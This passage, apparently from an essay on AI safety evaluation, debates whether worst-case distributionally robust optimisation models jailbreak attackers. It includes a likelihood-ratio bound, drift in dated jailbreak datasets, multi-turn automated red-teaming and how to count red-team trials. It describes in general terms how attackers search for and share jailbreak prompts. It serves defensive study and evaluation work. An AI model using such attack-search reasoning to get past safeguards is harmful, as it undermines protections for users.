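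Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an ambiguity set is a good model of an attacker. One view is that worst-case reasoning suits attackers in particular, because they look for the costliest prompts, which is also where the worst-case distribution puts its weight. Ordinary drift is not aimed at a model's failures, and *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) concedes that worst-case training need not help when a shift is not the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues point to deep connections between distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks made against it.

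A simple bound supports this view. Suppose an attacker draws n prompts from P, tries them all and then keeps using the one that works best. A prompt x can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most nP(x). The attacker's distribution Q therefore satisfies Q(x)/P(x) ≤ n, however the attacker selects from the draws. If such attackers send 5% of all prompts and the rest of the traffic is unchanged, the likelihood ratio for all traffic is at most 0.95 + 0.05n. The limit in the running example holds up to a ratio of 1.82, so it still holds if each attacker chooses from up to 17 prompts.

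The opposing view is that no fixed set can contain every shift, because attackers keep searching for new prompts after release. In the example, the guarantee no longer holds at 18 prompts, and a larger radius only delays this. Attackers also write prompts that P would never produce, for which the ratio is infinite from the start. They share what works, so how fast an attack spreads through the traffic need not depend on how hard it was to find. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collects ten months of dated prompts to study how attacks drift. A jailbreak detector that kept retraining on its own labels after the first month did as well as one with human labels for everything, which suggests that regular updating can handle much of the drift that a fixed set cannot.

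An average cost also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model meets a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports two kinds of test. One uses a fixed collection of attacks. In the other, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all of them.

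Such tests are harder to interpret than a sample of prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 probes, each depending on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. Another independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge shared between the trials. A developer who counted each probe as a trial would greatly overstate how well the test covers possible attacks.

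A worst-case set is easier to justify for harms that matter in bulk, such as spam or harassment, than for harms where a single successful attack is enough to cause the harm. With bulk harms, the main danger is that a known attack becomes more common, and the developer can update the set every few weeks. When one success is enough, the number of attempts matters more than the mix of prompts, and even a set that contained every attack would limit only how often attacks succeed on average.
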